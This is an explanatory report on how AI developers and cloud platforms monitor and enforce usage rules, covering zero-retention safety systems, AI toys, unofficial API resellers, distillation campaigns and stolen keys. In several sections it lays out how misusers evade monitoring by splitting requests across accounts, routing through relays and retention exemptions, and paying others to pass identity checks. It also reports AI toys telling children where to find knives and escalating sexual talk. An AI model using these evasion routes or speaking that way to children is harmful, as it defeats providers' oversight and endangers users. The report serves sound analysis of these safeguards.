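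OpenAI was testing PSP with a few customers in August and planned a wider launch and a technical white paper for September, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By November OpenAI listed two versions in its documentation. "ZDR with PSP" requires the customer to set up its own storage. OpenAI can impose "Private Retention with PSP" when it withdraws a customer's exemption for particular models. OpenAI then keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may not read them unless the law requires it.

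OpenAI's description of this second version no longer mentions keys held by the customer, which the August preview seemed to promise. The second version may also leave software with less data for finding patterns than Anthropic's 30-day rule does. OpenAI says flagged content and a sample of requests may be retained for automated review. Requests from an attacker that a single-request filter missed would then be kept only if they fell into the sample.

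Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared OpenAI and Anthropic in August in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Eight days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced a design in which participating customers hold the case and also receive the alert. Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Both companies accept this, and their systems still retain information but change who holds it.

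### When the customer is the attacker

EFS should work well when the customer is a victim. If a thief uses a bank programmer's login to look for flaws in another company's software, the bank wants to know. Its security team can call the programmer, which Anthropic's staff could not easily do, and can cancel the login within minutes. EFS should also work well, for the same reasons, when an employee misuses the model or an agent does something nobody asked for.

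If the customer itself is running the attack, the Safety Case goes to the attackers, who also hold the transcripts and the key. They can ignore it or report a false alarm, and Anthropic's staff cannot read the transcripts to check. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether it learns of a case before the customer reports on it, or what it does if no report arrives. Microsoft's process for OpenAI's models is clearer, since a customer that neither explains nor fixes confirmed abuse may lose access. On Bedrock, AWS runs the detection, so Anthropic would have to rely on AWS or the customer to tell it about any abuse.

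Anthropic's choice of customers reduces this risk. EFS is open only to eligible organisations, and few criminal groups could pose as a large American bank. The harder cases are honest businesses with a reason to ignore misuse. For example, an operator that sells a coding assistant built on Fable might learn from a Safety Case that its biggest client may be using the product to break into competitors' systems. The operator can investigate, but it will lose money if it finds misuse. Anthropic is already working to extend EFS to products like this when their business customers are themselves eligible.

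PSP deals better with customers who report nothing, because OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it without waiting to hear from them. The difficulty is judging the signal correctly. A firm hired to test companies' security will produce alarming signals every week, since its job is to break into networks, and to OpenAI it may look just like a criminal group. The firm could clear its name by sending transcripts, but those would reveal the weaknesses of clients it has promised confidentiality. A criminal group could send a few edited conversations, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy to compare them with. Gogia considered detection quite feasible and verification the hard part of such systems. Under PSP, the customer has to collect and check the evidence.

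EFS would be stronger if Anthropic received the same small signal that OpenAI does, plus a record of whether the customer has closed the case. This would reveal no prompts. Anthropic could then ask a bank why a severe case had stayed open for three weeks, and suspend access if it got no answer.

### Ten accounts at ten companies

Anthropic justified the June rule partly by the need to compare traffic across accounts. EFS can do this for one customer's accounts, such as the thousands of logins at a bank. In announcing their systems, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described how software would combine different customers' stored text. This would be awkward because each archive is protected by a different company's key and access rules, and a bank is unlikely to want software that carries information from its archive to a competitor's.

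In the earlier example, this is the attacker's best position. Someone with stolen logins at ten companies could send ten requests through each. At each company, the chance of three flags would be under 0.1%. Passing alerts to the developer would not help much, because there would usually be none to pass on. The developer would also need the individual flags and something that connected them, such as an internet address shared by all ten logins.

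That kind of sharing could work without anyone sending text. Each customer's system could report that it had flagged one request of a certain type from a certain address, and the developer could add up the reports. This would catch an attacker who used one address for everything. If a more careful attacker used ten, the remaining clues would be in the wording of the prompts, which the developer could not compare. These odds are only a rough guide, because systems that read the stored text might detect patterns better than a simple count of three flags does, though they would still process only ten requests at a time.

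This weakness partly predates EFS. An attacker who splits accounts between Bedrock and Anthropic's API leaves some of the text with AWS and the rest with Anthropic, even when both companies keep everything for 30 days. Opening ordinary accounts on a single platform is riskier for the attacker, because one company then holds all the text and can search it together. EFS and PSP do not change that, because neither replaces normal logging for customers without an exemption.

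### What the temporary exemptions leave unseen

From 1 September, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, so they could use the new models without waiting for EFS. It later added Fable 5.2. The public beta of EFS opened nearly twelve weeks after the offer began, and the ZDR exemption was still available in November.

During this period, nobody outside an exempt customer could look back at what its staff had asked. If a thief used a bank's login for a week and triggered no flag, the developer's software would have no stored traffic to search, and later investigators would depend on whatever logs the bank itself had kept. Some material could survive by accident. For example, Anthropic keeps files that a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes them, even under ZDR, but these would be much less useful to investigators than the conversations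 about them.

Anthropic says the exemption affects only the retention and review of stored data. Its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. These controls have some value because the classifiers can still block a plain request for a weapon, and an account that triggers them repeatedly can attract attention. In the worked example, the attacker with one account would face the same 32% chance as before.

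An attacker who avoids triggering the filter, or spreads the work over several exempt companies, would face much less risk. In the announcement granting the exemption, Anthropic wrote that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. It accepted that gap for a few months so that customers it trusted could start using its best public model.

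It also narrowed the exemption to customers' internal business applications, which excludes most products that serve the public. A bank's employees are easier to trace than a chatbot's users, and the bank has its own reasons to watch them. But Anthropic also lets the operators of certain products built on Claude offer ZDR to their eligible business customers, on terms it agrees with each operator. It then relies on those operators to know who is using the model.

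## Who enforces the rules inside a third-party app?

Operators promise to control their users whether or not they have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. A company that builds a talking toy on a hosted model has to accept the model developer's usage policy, and Amazon's rules too if it gets the model through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, AWS may look for breaches of its own acceptable use policy, its responsible AI policy and the model developer's policy. The toy company then writes its own terms for the parents. The child who talks to the toy hasn't agreed to any of these terms and may be too young to read them.

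Each company can check only part of what the next one has promised. A model developer that receives the traffic can see that a toy is discussing knives, but not whether the toy company tested the toy before selling it or whether a parent entered the child's real age in the app. On Bedrock the model developer usually sees no traffic, so AWS has to notice breaches of a policy that another company wrote.

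AWS then leaves much of the work to the operator. It sends an abuse report with a small sample of request numbers and expects an acknowledgement within 24 hours. The operator investigates, deals with the users responsible, fixes any weakness in the app and reports back. If it thinks AWS is mistaken, it should explain why, with example prompts where possible. But Bedrock's logging for customers is off by default, so an operator that never turned it on and kept no records of its own could not look up the text of the reported requests.

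### Extra duties for sensitive uses and for children

Developers add conditions for uses where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as the rule in the hospital example that a qualified person must review advice to stop a medication. On Bedrock, the developers' policies may also limit biometric identification, predictive policing and automated decisions about people. AWS says some of these limits are absolute and a developer may grant exceptions to others. It advises customers to ask their own lawyers and compliance staff whether a use is allowed before they build anything, so the operator is the first to check its own compliance.

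The rules on children differ more between developers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18, as Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Developers set separate rules for products that other businesses build with their models. Google forbids those businesses from using its AI in products intended for minors. Anthropic's usage policy allows such products if the operator follows additional guidelines. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models but requires them to "keep minors safe" and protect children from sexual, violent and self-harm content.

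OpenAI also gives operators tools for detecting harmful content. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) could not establish whether toy companies had to use these tools, or whether any did.

### What an operator can change

Some safeguards come with the model, and the operator has to set up the others. The operator's most important safeguard is usually the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app adds to every conversation.

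| Safeguard | Who controls it | How an operator can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Choose a model that refuses less, or describe the users falsely |
| Real-time classifiers | Developer or cloud platform | Describe the users falsely |
| System prompt | Operator | Leave out the users' age or the topics to avoid |
| Adjustable cloud filters | Operator | Set them loosely or never turn them on |
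| Age checks | Operator | Accept whatever age the user types |
| The app's own moderation | Operator | Do without it |

Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's adjustable filter, lets an operator list topics to refuse, set how strictly it blocks harmful content, and remove personal details. A toy company could use it to block all talk of weapons, while a writing app for crime novelists would need a looser setting. AWS leaves the choice to operators because no single setting would suit both products.

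Trained refusals are harder to remove, but they vary between models and even between versions of the same model. An operator that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose a safeguard without intending to.

### Instructions the model cannot verify

A model gets most of its information about an app from the system prompt. If the prompt describes the users as nurses on a hospital ward, the model can't check that against a nursing register, so it has to decide how much to rely on the description.

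OpenAI has dealt with this through an order of authority in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts OpenAI's own instructions first, then the operator's (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer"), then the user's. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Models should now serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of those values.

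Anthropic compares the operator to an employer in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude should follow an odd, unexplained instruction, as a new employee would, if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do, and examine one that loosens its behaviour more closely than one that tightens it. For example, Claude can comply if a toy company tells it never to discuss medicines, because little harm follows if the company's reason is bad. It should be more cautious if an operator says that all its users are doctors and that Claude may discuss lethal doses, because someone could die if the claim is false.

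This approach deals sensibly with operators that ask for too much, but it offers less protection when an operator forgets to mention something. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that it is talking to a child, and a five-year-old's speech usually contains many such signs. But a short question such as "where are the matches?" could come from anyone, and unless the system prompt mentions children, Claude may respond as it would to an adult.

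Classifiers have the same difficulty because they assess the same text. An operator that lies about its users may mislead both the model and the classifier.

### Labels for individual users

A developer can block one person instead of a whole app only if the operator sends safety identifiers, which OpenAI and others request. The operator can turn each username or email address into a scrambled code and attach it to that person's requests. The same login always produces the same code, so the developer can count a person's violations without learning who they are, and then refuse only the requests with that code.

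Without labels, the developer has to tolerate the misuse, ask the operator to find the culprit, or suspend everyone. An honest operator therefore has a good reason to send labels.

An operator that profits from an abusive user has a reason to send false user codes. It could give that user a new code every day, so the abuse would appear to the developer to come from many different users. The developer might grow suspicious if no code in an app ever appeared on two different days, but an operator that did this for only a few customers would be much harder to catch. Users can also get new codes without the operator's help. If an app lets anyone open a free account, a blocked user can return within a minute by signing up with a new email address.

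Labels would not have helped much with AI toys. A toy's label would probably identify the toy or the parent's account. If a teddy bear says something unsuitable to a child, the child has done nothing wrong, and blocking that bear would leave the same fault in all the others.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma with a speaker inside. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model on a web page. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for the tests that Murray and colleagues describe. One toy, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be tested. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

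In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or suggest asking an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma did worse on household dangers. Running GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. An owner could therefore change the bear's safeguards by choosing a different model from a menu.

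The problems were worse in longer conversations. After a researcher introduced a sexual topic, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed it in increasing detail and brought up new ones, including role play between teachers and students. In August of that year, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of that name, avoided most forbidden subjects even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so a researcher could not gradually lead it towards a subject. A short memory probably makes a toy duller to talk to, but any operator can choose it as a safeguard.

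These tests don't show how often children heard such things. The researchers were adults who deliberately probed the toys, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys' answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. But a company selling a teddy bear should expect children to say strange things to it for an hour, and an adult tester could have found these faults before the bear went on sale.

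Within a week of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys for a time. It then named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as its new supplier on its website, AFP reported. By December, FoloToy's bear was back on sale and behaving better, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI could stop supplying its models for the toy, but it could not take the toy off the market or see what it told children after the switch.

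Kumma also did well when PIRG retested it in 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy may have built better filters, or the new model may have suited a toy better. Either way, FoloToy could have fixed the problem before it sold the first bear.

### What developers ask new customers

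In March 2026 PIRG published a second investigation, into how a toymaker gets access to a model. Its researchers signed up for developer accounts and noted what each company asked. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers would use its models and whether their product was for minors.

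PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. One of the three was Anthropic's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so Anthropic's question did not prevent the experiment. A dishonest toymaker could also answer no. The question is still worth asking, because the developer can use honest answers to decide which accounts to watch more closely and has a clear reason to close an account later if its owner lied. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the investigation, said that if she ran an AI company she would at least want a list of everyone making products for children.

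Without such a list, a developer may not know which toys use its models. In December 2025 OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, used its API. PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini, although Google bans its use in products for minors. Google had also published a case study of Miko 3's maker, and it seemed to suggest that Gemini helped provide the safeguards in the company's toys.

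In March, months after its suspension, FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access remained revoked. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or bought the model through a company that had access. OpenAI could have searched its own traffic for prompts from FoloToy's talking bear, but it would have missed any sent through Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft does not pass prompts to OpenAI.

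In response, OpenAI told PIRG that its rules on minors apply to every business using its API, that it acts against businesses that break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. These classifiers may work well on content that is forbidden everywhere, such as sexual material about children, but they are less suited to catching answers that are acceptable for an adult but wrong for a small child.

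### Who found the faults

A plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw illustrates this difficulty. Contixo advertised it for children as young as three, promising "safe roleplay". In tests by NBC News in November 2026, the cat described the killings and rapes of Rohingya people in Myanmar and a Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). A student writing an essay might need these answers, so a developer's classifier could reasonably allow them unless it had information that a three-year-old was listening. Contixo was in the best position to know that.

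The strongest reason for leaving enforcement to operators is that they know who their product is for and can restrict it far more tightly than a developer could restrict a model that serves novelists, nurses and schoolteachers. The results from Curio's rocket suggest that some operators do this reasonably well.

But an operator that knows its users may still fail to enforce the rules. When Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, tested AI toys in January, 27% of the outputs were unsuitable for children, even though every product had safeguards. Alilo sells an AI bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot. After the bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025, Alilo promised a rigorous review. The bunny failed again in 2026, when it gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find knives and bleach.

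Operators can also fail in ways unrelated to the model's answers. Ropet, which makes a robotic pet called Kamomo, claims that its Minor Mode prevents the pet from taking new photos. During PIRG's 2026 tests, Kamomo unexpectedly photographed a researcher while the mode was on. The model's developer could have an excellent policy on children's privacy and still have no way of knowing that the pet took photos in Minor Mode.

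In most of these cases, companies acted after outsiders published findings or asked for comment. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull the Contixo cat from their online shops after NBC News contacted them. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the British government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a toy bunny by November. The bunny was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

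This pattern may make enforcement look worse than it is, because a developer that quietly closes a rule-breaking toymaker's account gets no headlines, and none of these reports counts such closures. But the known cases are hard to excuse, because the outsiders needed no special access. PIRG bought the toys and talked to them. OpenAI could have tested Kumma the same way for $99, and FoloToy, which made the bear, could have done so for less. Enforcement is also easier against small toymakers, because a developer loses little money by suspending one.

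Shops have since acted where the developers did not. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site, many of them promoted for children as young as three in listings that also gave an age range of 16 to 18. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that by early December Amazon had removed many of them, including toys from Alilo, Contixo, Curio and Miko, and that it now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, said a few toys had been missed. California will soon ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

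A shop has an advantage over the developer because it can remove a toy from sale without knowing which model is inside or whose account pays for it. But toys that families already own keep working for as long as the toymaker and its model supplier keep serving them. The campaigners asked Amazon and eBay to warn these families and offer them refunds.

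## How do unofficial resellers weaken identity and regional limits?

A company that a developer has suspended, or someone in a country where the developer doesn't sell, can try to buy the same model from a reseller. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China, but a busy unofficial market supplies them. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of one Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

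Other buyers, such as students, may use resellers because they have no payment card that OpenAI accepts or because they want a discount. Discounts can be very large, as in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. Matt Lenhard investigated how resellers undercut the official price. According to Willison's (2026) summary, they abuse free trials, send requests through companies' unprotected support bots, and sometimes pay with stolen cards, so someone else may be paying for the discounted access.

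### How a relay replaces the buyer's identity

The buyer's software sends its request to the relay with a key that the relay issued. The relay checks the key, picks a developer account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. The answer comes back through the relay, which records the usage so it can charge the buyer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes these steps for routing services in general. Honest and dishonest relays often run the same free software, and Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified were built on it.

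The developer therefore sees the name, payment card and internet address behind the pooled account. A buyer in Shanghai might look like a small company in Singapore. If the relay spreads one buyer's requests over the whole pool, the developer can't easily link them. In the earlier calculation, an attacker had to open ten accounts to stay under the limit of three flags, but a relay's customer gets that protection without opening any.

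A relay can also make many people look like one user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A record of the account's normal behaviour would have averaged the activity of all these customers.

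Disclosed routing services forward requests in much the same way as shadow APIs, but the developer can find out who runs them. One such service, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. Zhang and colleagues contrasted shadow APIs with documented channels, which have a verifiable company behind them, publish their terms and sell only in authorised regions. A developer can ask such a company to label its users or stop serving one of them. It has no such arrangement with a shadow API, which would reveal its own breach of the rules by labelling users honestly.

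Buyers know little more than the developer does. Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the customer's software specifies only the first relay. That relay may buy from another relay that the customer would not see.

### What buyers receive

Many users of shadow APIs are researchers. Zhang and colleagues found 92 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 whose published code called a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched other public code for the shadow APIs' addresses, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four services had closed before the team finished writing.

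The team tested three of the more popular services in depth between September and December 2025, checking eight models on each. It used fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one the service claimed to provide. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official GPT-5 price for it.

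This figure covers only three of the 17 services over a few months, so it doesn't show that almost half of shadow APIs cheat. A match also only suggests which model is behind a service. It doesn't prove it, or show what the seller intended. The method was right 96% of the time when the team tested it on models it had set up itself. In four of the 11 failures, the answers unexpectedly matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The reseller may have used whatever model was in its pool, or the method may have confused two related models.

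Passing the check did not guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet through them it correctly answered only about 37% of questions from an American medical licensing exam, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

Safety tests also became unreliable. The team sent harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards and scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. With one kind of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was. In other tests, the resold model gave more harmful answers than the official one, so there is no simple way to correct reseller results.

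When a reseller secretly substitutes another model, the sale may not bypass regional limits. For example, a buyer in China who pays for GPT-5 and receives GLM-4-9B has been cheated, but has not got around OpenAI's restrictions.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ten relays that charged less than the official price and ten that charged the same or more. For each model, they asked 25 questions five times each and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the others for answering differently. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result suggests but does not establish that cheaper relays are worse.

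The team retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may be noise, because several involved small differences and the team did not measure how often the official API would gain or lose a flag when compared with itself. Noise is less likely to explain the change in one relay, which had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second round, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, which would make sense if part of its traffic had started going to an older model. A buyer can therefore learn little from a single test about what a relay will deliver next month.

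Wu and colleagues also checked 3,332 answers to ordinary programming requests for harmful additions, such as a command to install a malicious package, and confirmed none. If every answer were an independent trial, the rate of confirmed cases would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence, but repeated requests to the same 20 services are hardly independent. The requests also contained no passwords or other secrets. The result is still useful evidence that relays don't routinely sabotage plain requests.

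Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The team could compare charges with usage at only one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens. They may have come from hidden instructions that the relay added or from false counting.

A relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model had refused a request on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues don't know why, but the operator may have feared losing its own upstream accounts. If so, the relay was helping to enforce the developer's rules out of self-interest.

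### Why the failure rates cannot be combined

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) searched for deliberate attacks by routers, or relays. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers touched AWS credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two used triggers designed to avoid detection.

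A programmer would struggle to notice a relay altering a model's responses. When Fu and colleagues altered responses on their way to four widely used coding agents, the agents' default protections stopped none of the attacks. The model developer's safeguards don't help, because the model may have given a good answer before the relay changed it.

The three studies counted different things in different markets.

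| Services tested | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three shadow APIs found through research code | Models whose fingerprint did not match | 11 of 24 |
| 20 relays with English sites that took cards or PayPal | Relays whose answers differed from the official ones, first round | 9 of 20 |
| The same 20 relays | Answers with confirmed malicious additions, both rounds | 0 of 3,332 |
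| 28 paid and 400 free routers from marketplaces and public communities | Routers that injected malicious code | 9 of 428 |

The nine relays with different answers and the nine that injected code cannot be meaningfully added together. Even the two searches for malicious code are hard to compare, because Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate requests, while Liu and colleagues tested for attacks on agents that use tools and carry credentials. A relay that attacks only when a request exposes something worth stealing would pass the first test but fail the second. Most of the routers that Liu and colleagues examined were also free, so their operators had to cover their costs some other way.

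None of these samples was random, and the rates aren't weighted by traffic. One large relay might serve more people than hundreds of free ones, so the share of bad relays is a poor estimate of the share of users who encounter one.

### Country and ownership rules

Regional limits on the same model can differ depending on which company sells it. In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through Azure, said nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China, who could use models hosted in Azure regions outside the mainland.

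In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional limits to cover ownership. It barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves operated. Anthropic said again in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that it did not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

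An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a country block. Software can automatically reject requests from Chinese internet addresses, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has a Singaporean address, bank account and staff, so someone has to find out who owns it. Anthropic can ask its direct customers who owns them. On a platform such as Bedrock, AWS holds the account and billing records, so Anthropic depends much more on what AWS checks and passes on. The same rule may therefore have a different effect on customers who come through AWS.

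A relay can defeat both identity and regional limits, since the company or person that passes the check is not the one using the model. Anthropic now asks some Claude users for photo identification and a live selfie. Tom's Hardware reports, citing the researcher Zilan Qian, that the resellers' suppliers have recruited people in lower-income countries to complete these checks in person.

### Distillation through resellers

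Some of the relays' customers are Anthropic's competitors. A competitor can use a model's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it picks up some of the first model's abilities. The technique is often legitimate. The American think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions. But a company can also distil a rival's model without permission, at far less cost than developing the same abilities itself.

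In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the labs together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a usage limit strict enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

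The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers, whose networks of accounts spread the traffic over Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A single prompt could look harmless, such as one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. On another company's cloud platform, Anthropic might see only part of this pattern. Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same groups on their own platforms and in some cases helped confirm who they were, and that it was sharing technical indicators with cloud providers. It did not say how the traffic was divided between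 its own API and the cloud platforms, so readers can't tell from what it said which route was easier to abuse.

Outsiders cannot verify much of the attribution because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Those records would be strong evidence. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it presented the findings as a reason to keep those limits.

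The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the labs gained from them. Anthropic wrote that the apparently rapid progress of Chinese labs depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. To establish this claim, Anthropic would have to compare a lab's model with a version trained without Claude's answers, and only the lab could easily do that.

### Later cases

By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, to which it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times the total it had reported for three labs in February. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several labs seem to have used the same resellers. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request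 for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). After an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, Uren (2026) was pessimistic about stopping the practice in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

A lab may not need access to Claude, because some relays save their customers' conversations and sell them. A lab that only buys saved transcripts has no account for Anthropic to ban. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that logged what their users wrote. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the exchanges. A customer who uses a relay for the discount may therefore be supplying the training data.

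Anthropic's regional limits can fail even when users aren't trying to get around them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user had chosen a Chinese model, but the records went to an American company.

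Safeguards that check the request itself worked better because they don't depend on the user's identity. Zhipu, another of the seven labs, tried to extract Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic says the model's safeguards foiled the attempt and Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker protections.

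Bans had a shorter effect in a case from May 2026. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR) to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies that had ZDR.

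## What happens when an approved customer's access is stolen or shared?

A reseller can use the account of a company that has already passed every check, rather than open accounts under false names, if it gets hold of that company's API key. An API key is the string of characters that software sends with each request to show which account to charge, and it works for anyone who has it. The reseller's requests then appear to come from a customer the cloud platform has vetted and perhaps served for years.

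Suppose a thief copies the key of the software firm in the hospital example. AWS attributes the thief's prompts to the firm and bills the firm for them. Anthropic receives no content from Bedrock, so it can't tell the thief's prompts from the patients'. Once the firm learns of the theft, it can replace the key in minutes. But if AWS finds out first, it may suspend the firm's whole account.

A company can be a victim of stolen access even if it has never used AI. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, describes intruders who take over an ordinary cloud account, send prompts through Bedrock and sell the access to others, while the account holder owes the charges. AWS logs each call to a model, but logging the prompts is optional. A company that doesn't use Bedrock has no reason to turn that on, and AWS notes that intruders rarely do so. The company could later find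 out how often somebody had used a model through its account, but not what they had used it for.

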